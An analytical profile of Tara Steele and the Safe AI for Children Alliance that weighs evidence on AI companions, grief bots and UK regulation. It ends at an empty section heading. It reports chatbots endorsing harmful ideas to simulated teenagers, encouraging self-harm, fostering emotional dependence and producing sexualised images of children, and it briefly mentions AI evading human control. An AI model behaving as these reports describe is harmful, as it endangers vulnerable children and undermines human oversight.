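# Tara Steele, director of the Safe AI for Children Alliance

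## Her career, her organisation and her public roles

Tara Steele is a British campaigner on the risks that artificial intelligence poses to children, and the director of the Safe AI for Children Alliance (SAIFCA). She is known mainly for the Non-Negotiables Framework, SAIFCA's proposal to build child-protection regulation around three things AI must never do, and for her warnings about AI companions. These are chatbots that offer personal, ongoing conversation, as a friend, confidant or partner would. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes them in *Understanding AI Companions* as "designed to simulate personal relationships".

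Steele is also interested in long-term AI safety, which concerns the dangers of much more capable AI, including loss of human control, rather than harms from today's products. The most distinctive part of her position is her wish to bring together campaigners for children and people who worry about superintelligence, two groups that have not always got on.

### Career

The main source for her working life is *Tara Steele*, a one-paragraph speaker biography on the website of Children and Screens, an American nonprofit that studies digital media and child development. According to this biography, Steele has worked as an intelligence officer in UK criminal law enforcement. Intelligence officers collect and assess information about crime for investigators to act on. She also has a first-class law degree, the highest grade of British honours degree, and "multiple certifications in AI governance,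 ethics and safety".

Speakers usually supply such paragraphs themselves, so this is probably her own summary. It includes no dates, employers or university, and doesn't say how she came to AI campaigning. It also omits who issued the certificates, which matters a little because certification in this field ranges from short online courses to professional credentials that require an exam.

Steele takes part in public discussion as a campaigner and has often shared a platform with researchers. At a December 2025 Children and Screens webinar on AI companions, the other panellists were a psychiatrist, a psychologist and the head of research at Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's media use. The transcript of a clip labels Steele "Dr", but the event's panel list gives her no title and her biography includes no doctorate.

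### The Safe AI for Children Alliance

According to Children and Screens, SAIFCA works to reduce AI risks to children "while helping society prepare for increasingly advanced AI systems". The first purpose concerns products that children already use, but the second is much broader, covering systems that nobody has built yet and all the adults and children who will live with them.

SAIFCA's newsletter has the same broad focus. Its tagline on the publishing platform Ghost is "Building a safe AI future", which doesn't mention children, though it appears there among the parenting newsletters, next to ones about video games and home education.

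Neither the biography nor the newsletter listing gives SAIFCA's founder, founding date, legal form, staff or funders. Steele's title is director, but it is unclear whether she also founded the organisation. The word "Alliance" suggests that it has member organisations, but neither source lists any. These are ordinary questions to ask about any group that lobbies on AI, because technology companies and wealthy donors fund much of the advocacy on every side.

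ICMEC Australia (the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children) has a coalition whose name is confusingly similar to SAIFCA's, the *Safer AI for Children Coalition*. Its members are experts and advocates from different sectors who work against child sexual exploitation and abuse involving AI. The coalition has a narrower focus than SAIFCA and has published terms of reference.

### Appointments, award and Parliament

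Steele is a council member of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes it as an independent nonprofit that connects experts from universities, policy groups, civil society and industry to promote research and shape policy. "AI safety" and "AI ethics" have often been separate camps, with safety people more concerned about future systems and ethics people about present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The association's name includes both, which makes it a good fit for someone with Steele's aims.

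She also sits on the strategy panel of AI in Education, most likely the British organisation of that name. Sir Anthony Seldon, then head of Epsom College, launched it with Alex Russell, chief executive of the Bourne Education Trust, which runs a group of schools. At the launch it described itself as independent and not for profit, with a governing body of teachers and exam board heads under the film-maker and parliamentarian Lord Puttnam.

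The founders of AI in Education thought schools could not leave AI to others. Bourne Education Trust's *AI in Education* describes the aim as adding "real-time, specific and informed advice" to the guidance that schools get from government and the technology industry. An advisory panel examines products and recommends some for trial in schools, according to University of Oxford's *Pioneering ‘AI in Education’ initiative launches*. King's College London's *Experts come together to discuss the future of artificial intelligence in education* reports on a one-day conference, held in partnership with AI in Education, where participants worked on a manifesto for the government. The organisation wants schools to use AI well, so Steele's seat there puts her among people broadly in favour of the technology.

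ASU+GSV, an American education and technology summit, named Steele one of its 2025 Leading Women in AI. ASU+GSV Summit's *2025 Leading Women in AI* reports more than 200 recipients. AI for Education, a company whose chief executive was also on the list, describes them in its *2025 Leading Women in AI Honors* as entrepreneurs, practitioners, innovators and leaders in AI and education. The award is evidence that people in that field know her work, but little evidence of whether her arguments are sound.

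Steele has also, according to her biography, "spoken in UK Parliament on AI risks". She may have given formal evidence to a select committee, which would have published the transcript under her name, or spoken at a talk or panel discussion hosted in the building by MPs or peers. They often host such events through all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal and have no official status. The biography gives no date, host or subject for her talk, and no committee record naming her or SAIFCA has come to light. A hosted event therefore seems more likely, though this is a guess.

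Otherwise she speaks mostly to parents and people who work with children. For example, she appeared on the parenting podcast Futurist(Mom), in an episode that Metacast's *The AI Dependency Trap* (2026) dates to 4 March 2026.

### Child protection and long-term safety

Steele's stated aim is to "bridge the gap between AI ethics, governance, and long-term AI safety". Ethics concerns what is right and wrong in building and using AI, such as whether it is wrong for a company to design a product to hold a lonely child's attention. Governance means the laws, regulators and company rules that make the answers to such questions binding. She also believes that protecting children today plays "a vital role in shaping a safer AI future for everyone".

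That last belief is a causal claim that could be wrong, and her biography contains no argument for it. The two goals could both be worthwhile but largely unrelated, or they could compete for the limited attention of ministers and journalists.

Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film-maker turned peer who chairs the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, took something close to the last view in November 2023. The British government was hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first international summit on the dangers of the most advanced systems. On the summit's second day, Kidron spoke at an event that Queen Mary University ran in London. The transcript, 5Rights Foundation's *Baroness Kidron on Putting Children at the Start of the AI debate*, opens with her complaint that the summit had pushed children to the fringes. She was referring to a fringe event earlier that week,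 where the Home Secretary, the National Crime Agency and the Internet Watch Foundation had set out the scale of AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Kidron had been working with a covert police unit and had spent six months looking at such material. When the prime minister said criminals *could* use AI for it, Kidron replied that they already were.

Creating, distributing and consuming such abuse material was already a crime in Britain under at least three laws, the oldest from 1978, but the models and plug-ins that people had trained to produce it were legal. She therefore asked for specific changes to the law, some of which could go into bills then before Parliament. These included an offence of training a model on abuse material and a requirement of informed consent before anyone used images in training, so that nobody could scrape a child's photograph from a school website. She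 thought the same legal approach would work far beyond this crime. Data protection, consumer safety, intellectual property and human rights law already applied to AI, and she said routine enforcement would "radically change" how companies developed and deployed it. She argued that it would be prudent to try this before raising the alarm about existential threats.

She also objected to the alarm about AI replacing humanity. She thought it made people feel that nothing they do will matter, whereas they know their answer when asked whether they want to supercharge the creation of child abuse material. She cited climate change as an example of how a question can grow so big that people overlook immediate, practical steps and wait for a single fix. She doubted that computer systems, however powerful, had any agency unless human systems gave them free rein. She suspected the motives of the technology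 companies. Their leaders were telling society to control future AI while, in her account, failing to apply existing rules on privacy and children's rights to their own models. She called existential threat "the language of tech exceptionalism", meaning the idea that technology is too special for ordinary law.

Steele could accept much of this. No one who wants immediate protection for children has a reason to oppose enforcing existing law, and Kidron's wish to start the AI debate with children is very close to Steele's own. They differ over whether the long-term danger deserves a place in the same campaign. Kidron's case assumes that AI is one of the human-built systems "over which we still have agency". People who work on long-term safety worry about losing that agency. If they are right, enforcing consumer law will not be enough, however thoroughly regulators do it.

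In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, a British government minister said that one priority of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, was to track capabilities that would help AI evade human control (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The institute was also supporting a consortium distributing £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

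Some politicians have reversed Kidron's order of priority. In a debate on 8 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Baroness Cass, a paediatrician, shared another peer's concern about what chatbots do to children's well-being but said she was "even more worried about the risks of development of superintelligence". Another speaker had suggested a five-year window, and she feared it might be shorter. Her remark mentions children only briefly before turning to superintelligence, which is a fair example of what bothered Kidron.

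Steele rejects the ranking, and in 2026 others did too. *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the founder of Google's trust and safety team called in September for a slowdown in AI development and warned about harm to children. A month later, Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, described a campaign group whose top goals included both preventing catastrophic risk and protecting against digital fakes.

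Kidron's speech suggests a political reason why the two causes might help each other, rather than merely share a platform. Children have no votes, but they have stronger legal rights than adults, and most adults of every ideology want life to go well for them. A law about children may therefore pass where a general AI law would stall, and once it passes, there is a regulator with staff, powers and some experience of testing AI systems.

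There is also a technical reason. Steele said at the December 2025 webinar that chatbots frequently give children dangerous advice, such as encouragement to hurt themselves. Presumably no developer wants that, and if companies cannot reliably prevent it in their current products, there is less reason to trust them to control far more capable ones. Both arguments fit Steele's beliefs, though neither appears in her biography.

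Kidron's foundation has since moved somewhat closer to this position, without describing AI as an existential threat. 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* sets out a process for developers to identify and reduce the known risks of AI to children and prepare for the "known unknowns". In July 2026, 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* called for "precertification", which would require companies to show that a system affecting children was safe before putting it on the market. The coalition complained that regulators too often deal with individual harms after they occur and leave alone the commercial incentives that produce unsafe systems. People who worry about superintelligence make much the same complaint, and many of them also want proof of safety before release.

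But the fit is only partial, because a company can satisfy many child-protection rules by checking ages and keeping children out, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. A test before sale also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, where a loss of control could also begin. Steele's belief is much more convincing for rules that force developers to change how a system behaves for everybody than for rules that only decide who may use it.

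## The Non-Negotiables Framework and her case for regulation

The three rules in SAIFCA's framework concern what AI does rather than who may use it. Steele listed them at the December 2025 webinar, whose transcript Children and Screens published:

- AI should never produce sexualised images of children.
- AI should never be designed to make children emotionally dependent.
- AI should never encourage children to harm themselves.

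Steele said SAIFCA picked three non-negotiables that it considered "completely uncontroversial". They are meant to support what she described as a larger "scaffolding of regulation to protect children specifically". Presumably, no minister or company wants to argue in public against rules like these, so the debate would move on to what compliance requires. For example, someone would have to test the products, and a regulator would need the power to withdraw those that fail. Once testing and enforcement were in place for three harms, Parliament could extend them to others. Steele referred the audience to SAIFCA's website for the framework and did not discuss legal duties, tests or penalties.

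The rules are more controversial than she thinks. In August 2026, ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, published *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a list of dos and don'ts for lawmakers. It recommends that they address children's conversations with chatbots about suicide, which is close to SAIFCA's rule on self-harm. But it also advises them not to perpetuate the "addiction" narrative or "scapegoat sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. Steele could reply that ITIF only doubts that chatbots are addictive, and would hardly defend a company that set out to make them so. That's probably true, but ITIF's agreement would then mean little, because anyone can accept a rule they believe no product breaks.

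The wording also makes the dependence rule harder to enforce than the others. A tester can check a system's output for sexualised images or encouragement of self-harm. But to show that a company *designed* a chatbot to make children dependent, a regulator needs evidence of the company's purpose or has to infer it from the product's features.

### Whether all three harms already occur

Steele told the webinar that "all those three things are happening". The evidence is strongest for images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it taken down, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The true number is surely higher, because the charity can only count what it finds.

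Much of this material comes from offenders rather than companies. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) describes dark web forums where offenders discuss how easy the images are to make. One user praised a model for being uncensored and looked forward to other people's adaptations of it. Rules for developers can affect future releases, but they cannot recall models that offenders have already downloaded.

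The rule fits mainstream products much better. In February 2026, MPs wrote to the Technology Secretary to complain about an image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In the letter, published as TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), they said the feature had led to millions of sexualised images, including thousands that appeared to be of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at about three million. One company ran the tool on its own servers and could have restricted it before launch.

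The best evidence on self-harm comes from tests in which adults pose as children. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American campaign group, had researchers register child accounts on Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented characters. In 50 hours they recorded 669 harmful interactions, counting each reply that contained harmful content as one. Grooming and sexual exploitation accounted for 296. The rest fell into categories that included emotional manipulation, and violence and self-harm. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic that works on technology policy, also cites studies in which chatbots produced diets suited to eating disorders and personalised suicide notes for minors.

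Such tests are enough to show that products break a rule that something must never happen. They are a poor guide to how often real children get the same replies, because the testers were looking for failures and some of them work for campaigns that want the products restricted.

CIPPIC reports that OpenAI and Character.AI faced several lawsuits in 2025 alleging wrongful death, sexual exploitation and negligence. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, who moderated the webinar, said ChatGPT had "kind of urged" a teenager to kill himself. These cases are serious, but a lawsuit presents one side's account, and a court has to decide what the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes.

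Steele's claim is weakest on dependence. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for the state's lawmakers, found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, which it attributed partly to how new the technology is. It found growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with such harm, but this could be because lonely or unhappy children turn to chatbots.

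A further question is whether companies *design* for dependence. When Common Sense Media published its tests of companion apps in April 2025, its chief executive, James Steyer, said the apps were designed to create attachment and dependency (*AI Companions Decoded*, 2025). Anne Maheux, the psychologist on the webinar panel, more cautiously thought that companies have an incentive to build tools that children use for longer and invest more in. On her account, dependence could be a side effect of trying to hold children's attention, and a company could truthfully say it never intended this. SAIFCA's rule would be stronger if it covered designs *likely* to make children dependent, whatever the designer intended.

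### Toys, medicines and aircraft

Steele finds it odd that regulating AI is controversial. She argues that chatbots are products that can harm children, and that society regulates other products that can do so, citing children's toys, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulating a new technology is extraordinary. It is less helpful on what the regulation should be, because her three examples are regulated very differently. A British toy maker can usually assess its own product against published standards. A medicine needs a licence, which the regulator grants only after examining clinical trials. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design and then collect reports of faults and near misses for as long as the aircraft flies. Regulating chatbots like toys would be fairly cheap and quick, while regulating them like medicines could keep a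 product from children for years.

Aviation may be the closest fit. A toy stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a company can change a chatbot overnight, and no test before launch can cover all the conversations children will have with it. Dependence presumably builds over weeks, so a few hours of testing would miss it. A regulator would therefore need reports from real use. The Virginia report lists incident reporting and independent safety testing among the things commercial chatbots lack.

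ITIF wants much lighter regulation. It mainly recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents, and it encourages industry to regulate itself through best practices. Steele also wants parents to have information, and SAIFCA has written a guide for them, but in her closing remark at the webinar she said that protecting children from these dangers shouldn't be parents' job. Steyer made a similar point to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, after a California teenager who had used ChatGPT took his own life. He said parental controls were hard to use and easy for young people to bypass, and that they put a burden on parents that belonged with the companies.

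During the webinar, Robb asked the panel what they would recommend to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, if they could meet him. Steele called her answer "a little bit of a question-dodge". She didn't think company heads should be making these decisions. She thought the risk to children was so great that people should come together "as a global society" and demand regulation. She saw a place for suggesting improvements to companies, but thought they ultimately needed binding rules.

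Maheux strongly agreed but still answered the question. She thought Altman might care about his public image after seeing what social media did to Mark Zuckerberg's reputation, and that a large enough coalition could use this to get safer products. Andrew Clark, a child and forensic psychiatrist, had more faith in lawsuits, since companies tend to make changes after they are sued over a bad outcome.

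Both routes can work faster than legislation. OpenAI announced plans to make ChatGPT safer for young people while it was under public pressure over the California teenager's death. But this example also supports Steele's case, because the changes came after a child had died, and a company can reverse voluntary changes. Concern for reputation also doesn't restrain small, unknown app makers.

### Whether a human-like chatbot can avoid creating dependence

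SAIFCA believes that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Steele said so when a viewer asked why society couldn't put the genie back in the bottle. She thinks AI in general is here to stay, but that society could still refuse specific applications such as companions. She said SAIFCA's view was "exactly the same" as that of Common Sense Media.

Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* recommends no companions for under-18s and calls for age checks that go beyond asking users how old they are. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *AI Chatbots* (2026) doesn't go quite so far, but it tells parents that companions "are not safe tools for children". ITIF opposes both a ban on chatbots for all minors and compulsory age checks for all users. The age checks are a drawback of SAIFCA's position, since a service cannot reliably keep children out without asking adults to prove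 their age as well.

Steele suspects that no companion could ever satisfy the rule on dependence. If she is right, an age limit would be easier to justify. When Robb asked what a successful companion that didn't foster dependence would look like, Steele wondered whether one was possible, because an AI that converses like a human is already "building a relationship". As evidence, she said young people had told her they felt compelled to say please, thank you and goodbye to ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT.

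This is thin evidence for dependence. People are polite out of habit, and a child can be fond of a teddy bear without relying on it in a worrying way. Steele needs a further step to get from a relationship to dependence, and her talk earlier in the webinar suggests one. She said that chatbots respond, adapt and feel personal, and that for some children they "begin to feel like the only thing that really listens". If the qualities that make a chatbot pleasant to talk to also draw lonely children away from people, designers cannot remove the danger without giving up the product.

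Maheux said she very much agreed, but she treated attachment as a matter of degree. She suggested that companies could make companions less personalised and less like games, stop them remembering everything from past conversations, and make them sound more robotic. Robb liked the last idea, though he too found it hard to imagine an agent that sounds human without creating any attachment.

*Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, offers some support for treating human-like design as a matter of degree. It describes a range of features. The mild ones include a chatty phrase such as "Sure thing!" and the three dots that make a chatbot appear to be typing. The stronger ones include emotional support, constant agreement and sexual role-play. These features probably don't all carry the same risk.

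If Steele is right, no design standard can satisfy SAIFCA's rule, and companies can comply only by keeping children away. Her reasoning also applies beyond companions. The chatbot in her example was ChatGPT, which many children use for homework, and a ban that followed her argument would cover it and any tutor that talks in a friendly way. She said educators saw great potential in some chatbot-based tools for neurodiverse children, although she couldn't vouch for this herself. SAIFCA would have to explain how these tools differ from companions, using a criterion other than whether they talk like a human.

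If Maheux is right, a regulator could write a design standard for products that children use. It might forbid rewards for daily use, limit the chatbot's memory and stop it from claiming to have feelings. An inspector could check all of this without proving what the company intended or waiting for a child to become dependent. But nobody yet knows how much each feature contributes, so a product might meet the standard and still make children dependent. Some of the changes could also make a chatbot less safe. If it keeps no record of earlier conversations, it can't take into account that a child who seems cheerful today was talking about self-harm last week.

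Later, answering a question about neurodiverse children, Clark said that children in his practice who struggle with social skills often "fall into a pit" with AI companions because talking to the AI is so much smoother than talking to people. They then find it hard to use anything they learned in the real world. But he liked the idea of children practising with AI while a human encourages them to try the skill with real people. He had seen therapists and AI used together in this way and thought the approach had a future.

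He is wary of companions at home, and told parents there was a role for saying no and that the burden of proof should be on the companies. His view fits best with a general age limit with an exception for supervised treatment, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug that no shop may sell to a child. Steele's comparison with medicines is compatible with such an exception, and even ITIF wants clear standards for "licensed AI professional services". On the present evidence, an age limit for companions with an exception for therapy, plus a design standard for the general chatbots that children will use anyway, looks more workable than a total ban or a design standard alone.

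### How the rules compare with UK law

The notes for Steele's episode of Futurist(Mom) describe today's AI as "an unregulated experiment on the next generation". This is an exaggeration in Britain, where the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. However, the Act covers only some chatbots.

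Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a minister's written answer from early 2026, which says that the Act applies to generative AI services that let users share content with one another, search live websites or publish pornography. It does not cover a companion app that only talks to one child in private. An MP raised this in a Commons debate on 12 November 2025, recorded by Westminster Brief, and said that some of the most acute harms occurred with one-to-one chatbots. The minister replied that the government had already commissioned further work.

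British law comes closer to SAIFCA's rule on images than to its other two rules. Baroness Kidron complained in 2023 that the images were illegal but the software for making them was not. The Crime and Policing Act, which Parliament passed in 2026, banned people from making, having or sharing AI software built to produce such images, as Chris Sherwood, head of the children's charity NSPCC, explains in The House's *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI* (2026). The Act also tackles "manuals" that teach offenders how to use AI for abuse.

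SAIFCA's rule is still broader in two ways. Its term "sexualised" covers degrading pictures that may not meet the legal definition of an indecent image. The rule also applies to any tool, whatever its purpose. The new offence concerns tools *designed* for abuse, so it would not obviously apply to a general image editor like Grok's, which produced such pictures because its safeguards were too weak.

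The Online Safety Act covers the right content on self-harm but, oddly, not every chatbot that could produce it. Services under the Act must keep material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders from children. A minister confirmed in October 2025 that these duties can apply to harmful advice from a chatbot if the Act regulates the service (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law may therefore treat two chatbots differently even if they give a child the same dangerous advice, because one can search the web and the other answers only from what it learned in training.

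The rule would also not cover some bad advice. Sherwood quotes a 16-year-old who told Childline, the NSPCC's helpline, that his father kicked and shouted at him. The boy had asked an AI what to do, and it told him to stay calm and not provoke his father. That isn't encouragement to self-harm, so a chatbot could give this answer without breaking any of SAIFCA's three rules, which are a minimum.

British law protects children least against dependence on chatbots. The duties ministers describe concern content, but a chatbot that tells a child every night that it will always be there for her has produced nothing illegal, and no single message is harmful.

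In April 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee proposed changes that would help. Its letter to ministers, *Consultation on “Growing up in the online world”* (2026), concerned a government consultation on protecting children online. The committee asked for the Online Safety Act to be amended to cover chatbots that use closed databases rather than searching the live web. It also asked companies to remove features that can cause "behavioural addiction" from AI services as well as social media. This second change would set a design standard of roughly the kind Maheux suggested, without requiring proof of what a company intended.

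Like Steele, the committee makes a comparison with toys. It wants companies to show that a new feature or service meets safety standards before it goes on the market, as a toy maker must. The committee's letter doesn't mention SAIFCA. In it, the committee credits evidence from clinicians, bereaved families and experts on both sides, most of it about social media. Toys are an obvious comparison for anyone writing about children and product safety, so the overlap isn't evidence that Steele influenced the committee.

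The committee asked ministers to reply by 27 May 2026, and any measures the government adopts after the consultation would alter this comparison. MPs were still pressing the point in June. UK Parliament's *EDM (Early Day Motion) 332* (2026), which forty MPs had signed to put their opinion on record, called chatbots built into children's social media a "blind spot". Those chatbots are part of services where users share content, which the Online Safety Act already covers in principle, so the MPs were evidently worried about more than the gap for private, one-to-one apps.

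## Her warnings about AI companions and grief bots

The fullest record of Steele speaking in public is the transcript of *AI Companions and Kids*, a Children and Screens webinar held on 10 December 2025. Robb, Maheux and Clark had already covered much of the topic, so she kept her general case against companions short and gave more time to grief bots, which imitate a dead person.

Steele argues that a chatbot seems to a child like someone who cares about them and understands them, so the child rarely thinks of it as a cleverly designed app. The child comes to trust it, but the relationship is "entirely one sided", which creates "a real power imbalance". She says a child who trusts a chatbot is inclined to follow its dangerous advice, such as to run away from home. She expects more harm, because the children in the known cases were early adopters of the technology.

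### Whether children trust chatbots

Steele didn't say who holds the power in this relationship, but presumably she meant the company behind the chatbot. The child confides in a product whose behavior the company decides. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that about a quarter of American teenagers who had used companions had shared personal information with them, such as their real name, location or secrets.

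That figure comes from a Common Sense Media survey that Robb presented at the start of the webinar. The survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, run in April and May 2025, found that 72% had tried a companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) called this "mainstream teen behavior". About a third of users had discussed something serious with an AI instead of a person, which is better evidence of trust than the share who had tried one.

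The 72% may also be too high. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" that teenagers can text or talk to whenever they want. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the definition could include ChatGPT and Claude if teenagers used them that way. Robb himself wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he still thought the true number was large. Maheux told the webinar that most of the children she had talked to said they didn't use companions.

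A Gallup study from November 2026 found a much lower figure. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion. The two surveys covered different ages and countries, so the gap doesn't prove either wrong. Gallup also found that 68% had asked AI for advice. The advice figure may matter more to Steele's argument, since a child can follow bad advice from a chatbot they don't regard as a friend.

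Steele may overstate how far children forget that they are talking to an app, but her argument doesn't depend on this, because people can trust a chatbot they know is artificial. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 9% of the children who used AI, sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. This is a small minority, but Steele was most worried about a minority, the children who feel that nobody else listens.

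It is unclear whether companions make such children lonelier. In the 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend. But the loneliness may come first, or something else, such as trouble at school, may cause both. Both research teams acknowledge that a survey that questions each child once can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same children over time, or give a randomly chosen group access and compare it with the rest.

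Maheux cited research in which talking to an AI eased adults' loneliness for a while, but their loneliness tended to grow in the long term. She thought the same was likely for children, though she had no data on them. She also worried that children can't practise caring for others on a chatbot that needs nothing from them. The notes for Steele's Futurist(Mom) episode contain a similar warning about empathy, but they are the host's summary and don't quote her.

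### Whether chatbots give children dangerous advice

Clark had tested this himself in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He posed as three troubled teenagers to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, therapy apps and two companions. Each teenager proposed two bad ideas to each chatbot, for 60 tests in all. The conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Clark pressed the chatbots to take a clear position. He counted an endorsement only if a chatbot explicitly supported the idea.

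| Idea | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Stay in one's room for a month, with no human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of school during a manic episode | 4 |
| "Cross over" to join AI friends in eternity | 3 |
| Go on a date with a 24-year-old teacher, at age 14 | 3 |
| Take a knife to school | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports 19 endorsements, or 32%, although the numbers in his tables add up to 20. By his count, the companions did worst, supporting 58% of the ideas, compared with 25% for the other eight chatbots. Both companions asked users to confirm they were adults when opening an account, but then readily kept talking to someone who claimed to be much younger.

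These results only partly support Steele's claim. The chatbots firmly opposed cocaine, and nearly all opposed the knife. They did badly when an idea sounded like self-care or when the teenager hinted at suicide. The sample was also small, Clark chose it himself, and as he went along he praised the chatbots for being supportive, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Later research shows a similar pattern. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing tests and finds that newer models respond much better to a direct statement of suicidal intent. They still miss hints that a teenager spreads over several messages, and companions tend to do worse than general chatbots. Results vary a lot between tests. In one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, and 44% of the chatbot's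 responses were harmful.

These tests cannot show whether real children follow the advice. Steele said they "will often listen", which is plausible, but Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or their willingness to seek help. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, such as that of Adam Raine, the California teenager who took his own life after using ChatGPT. His parents allege that it made him psychologically dependent by validating whatever he expressed, LAist reported.

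### Whether more harm is coming

Steele's belief that the known cases are "the tip of the iceberg" is a forecast, which she presented as her own view. Its premise about early adopters is doubtful because, according to Robb's figures, most American teenagers had already tried a companion months before she spoke. The premise is more plausible for younger children. In Maheux's data from an app that parents use to monitor phones, about half of the children over 13 used generative AI apps, compared with only about 10% of those aged 8 and 9.

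The first children to form close attachments to chatbots may also have been more vulnerable than those who come later. If so, the rate of harm could fall as use spreads, even while the number of cases rises. Companies also change their products. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) reports that Character.AI has introduced age restrictions, and that the company and Google settled a lawsuit with Megan Garcia and other parents over their children's deaths.

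Bereaved parents have become more prominent since the webinar. In April 2026, as Congress prepared to consider a bill to ban chatbots from interacting with under-18s, Garcia and the Raines were among those who urged it to act (Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026)). But both families lost their sons before Steele made her forecast. Education Week, which published Klein's article, has since reported a lawsuit over a 13-year-old who used Google's Gemini to talk about her mental health. New lawsuits fit Steele's forecast, but they can also reveal older harm. Without a regular count of such cases, nobody can say how much the harm has grown.

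### Grief bots and bereaved children

To make a grief bot, a user describes the dead person and supplies messages, photos or videos. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then writes new replies in that person's style. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes a bot its writer made of their father from about a dozen emails and letters and a 100-word description. Some of its replies sounded like him, but others sounded like a news article, because the model fills gaps with patterns from the other people's writing it was trained on.

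More than half a dozen platforms now offer grief bots, and developers say millions of people use them, according to a *Nature* article quoted in The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife*. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* explains that many mourners use ordinary companion apps instead because these are cheaper and easier. A law covering only specialist services would therefore miss many grief bots.

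Steele imagined a well-meaning adult giving a grief bot to a bereaved child, or an older child downloading one alone. She said designers had done very little research into whether this could disrupt the child's grieving and cause lasting damage.

She is right about the lack of research. The closest study, *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* (Yockel, Sleiman and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 294 professionals who support children through the loss of a parent. It didn't test any children, and it reported that nobody had yet tested the psychological effects of grief bots. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026), a review of the evidence, cited this survey for concerns about children.

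The professionals' answers were inconsistent. While 93% agreed that interacting with an AI likeness of the dead parent could help a grieving child, only 49% thought AI was appropriate when asked specifically about a child who had lost a parent to cancer. None thought the right time to introduce it was after the death, which is when Steele imagines a child receiving a grief bot. Those who chose a time preferred the parent's diagnosis, treatment or hospice care. Starting earlier would at least let the parent help make the bot and decide what it may say.

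The evidence from mourners is limited but more encouraging than Steele's account. In a 2023 study described by Scientific American, ten grieving people said their bots helped in ways people could not, partly because the bots never lost patience with their grief. The researchers had expected users to withdraw from other people, but the users seemed to socialise more easily.

By contrast, Manevich and Haber cite a later study in which people who wanted a digital bond with the dead had more severe prolonged grief about five months afterward. The study measured the wish for a bond rather than the effect of using a bot, and people whose grief is already severe may want such a bond more.

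Parents can't learn much about young children from either result. The ten mourners all understood that they were talking to a machine. Young children tend to overestimate what voice assistants such as Alexa know and to think they have feelings, according to earlier research cited by Yockel and colleagues. A child might therefore believe that a dead parent is still there and answering. Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist who studies grief, told Scientific American that grieving involves learning that someone is gone forever. A grief bot could plausibly make this harder for a child, but that remains a hypothesis. On the current evidence, parents have good reason not to give a child a grief bot without professional support, but researchers shouldn't rule out using the bots in therapy.

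Steele's second objection is that the dead person may never have agreed to being imitated. Letting your family keep your letters is different from letting a company write new ones in your name. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona, an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey, whom the defendant had shot dead, delivered a statement of forgiveness. Pelkey had no say in the avatar. His sister wrote the statement based on what she believed he would have said, and the judge praised the avatar.

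### Selling, persuasion and avatars of living people

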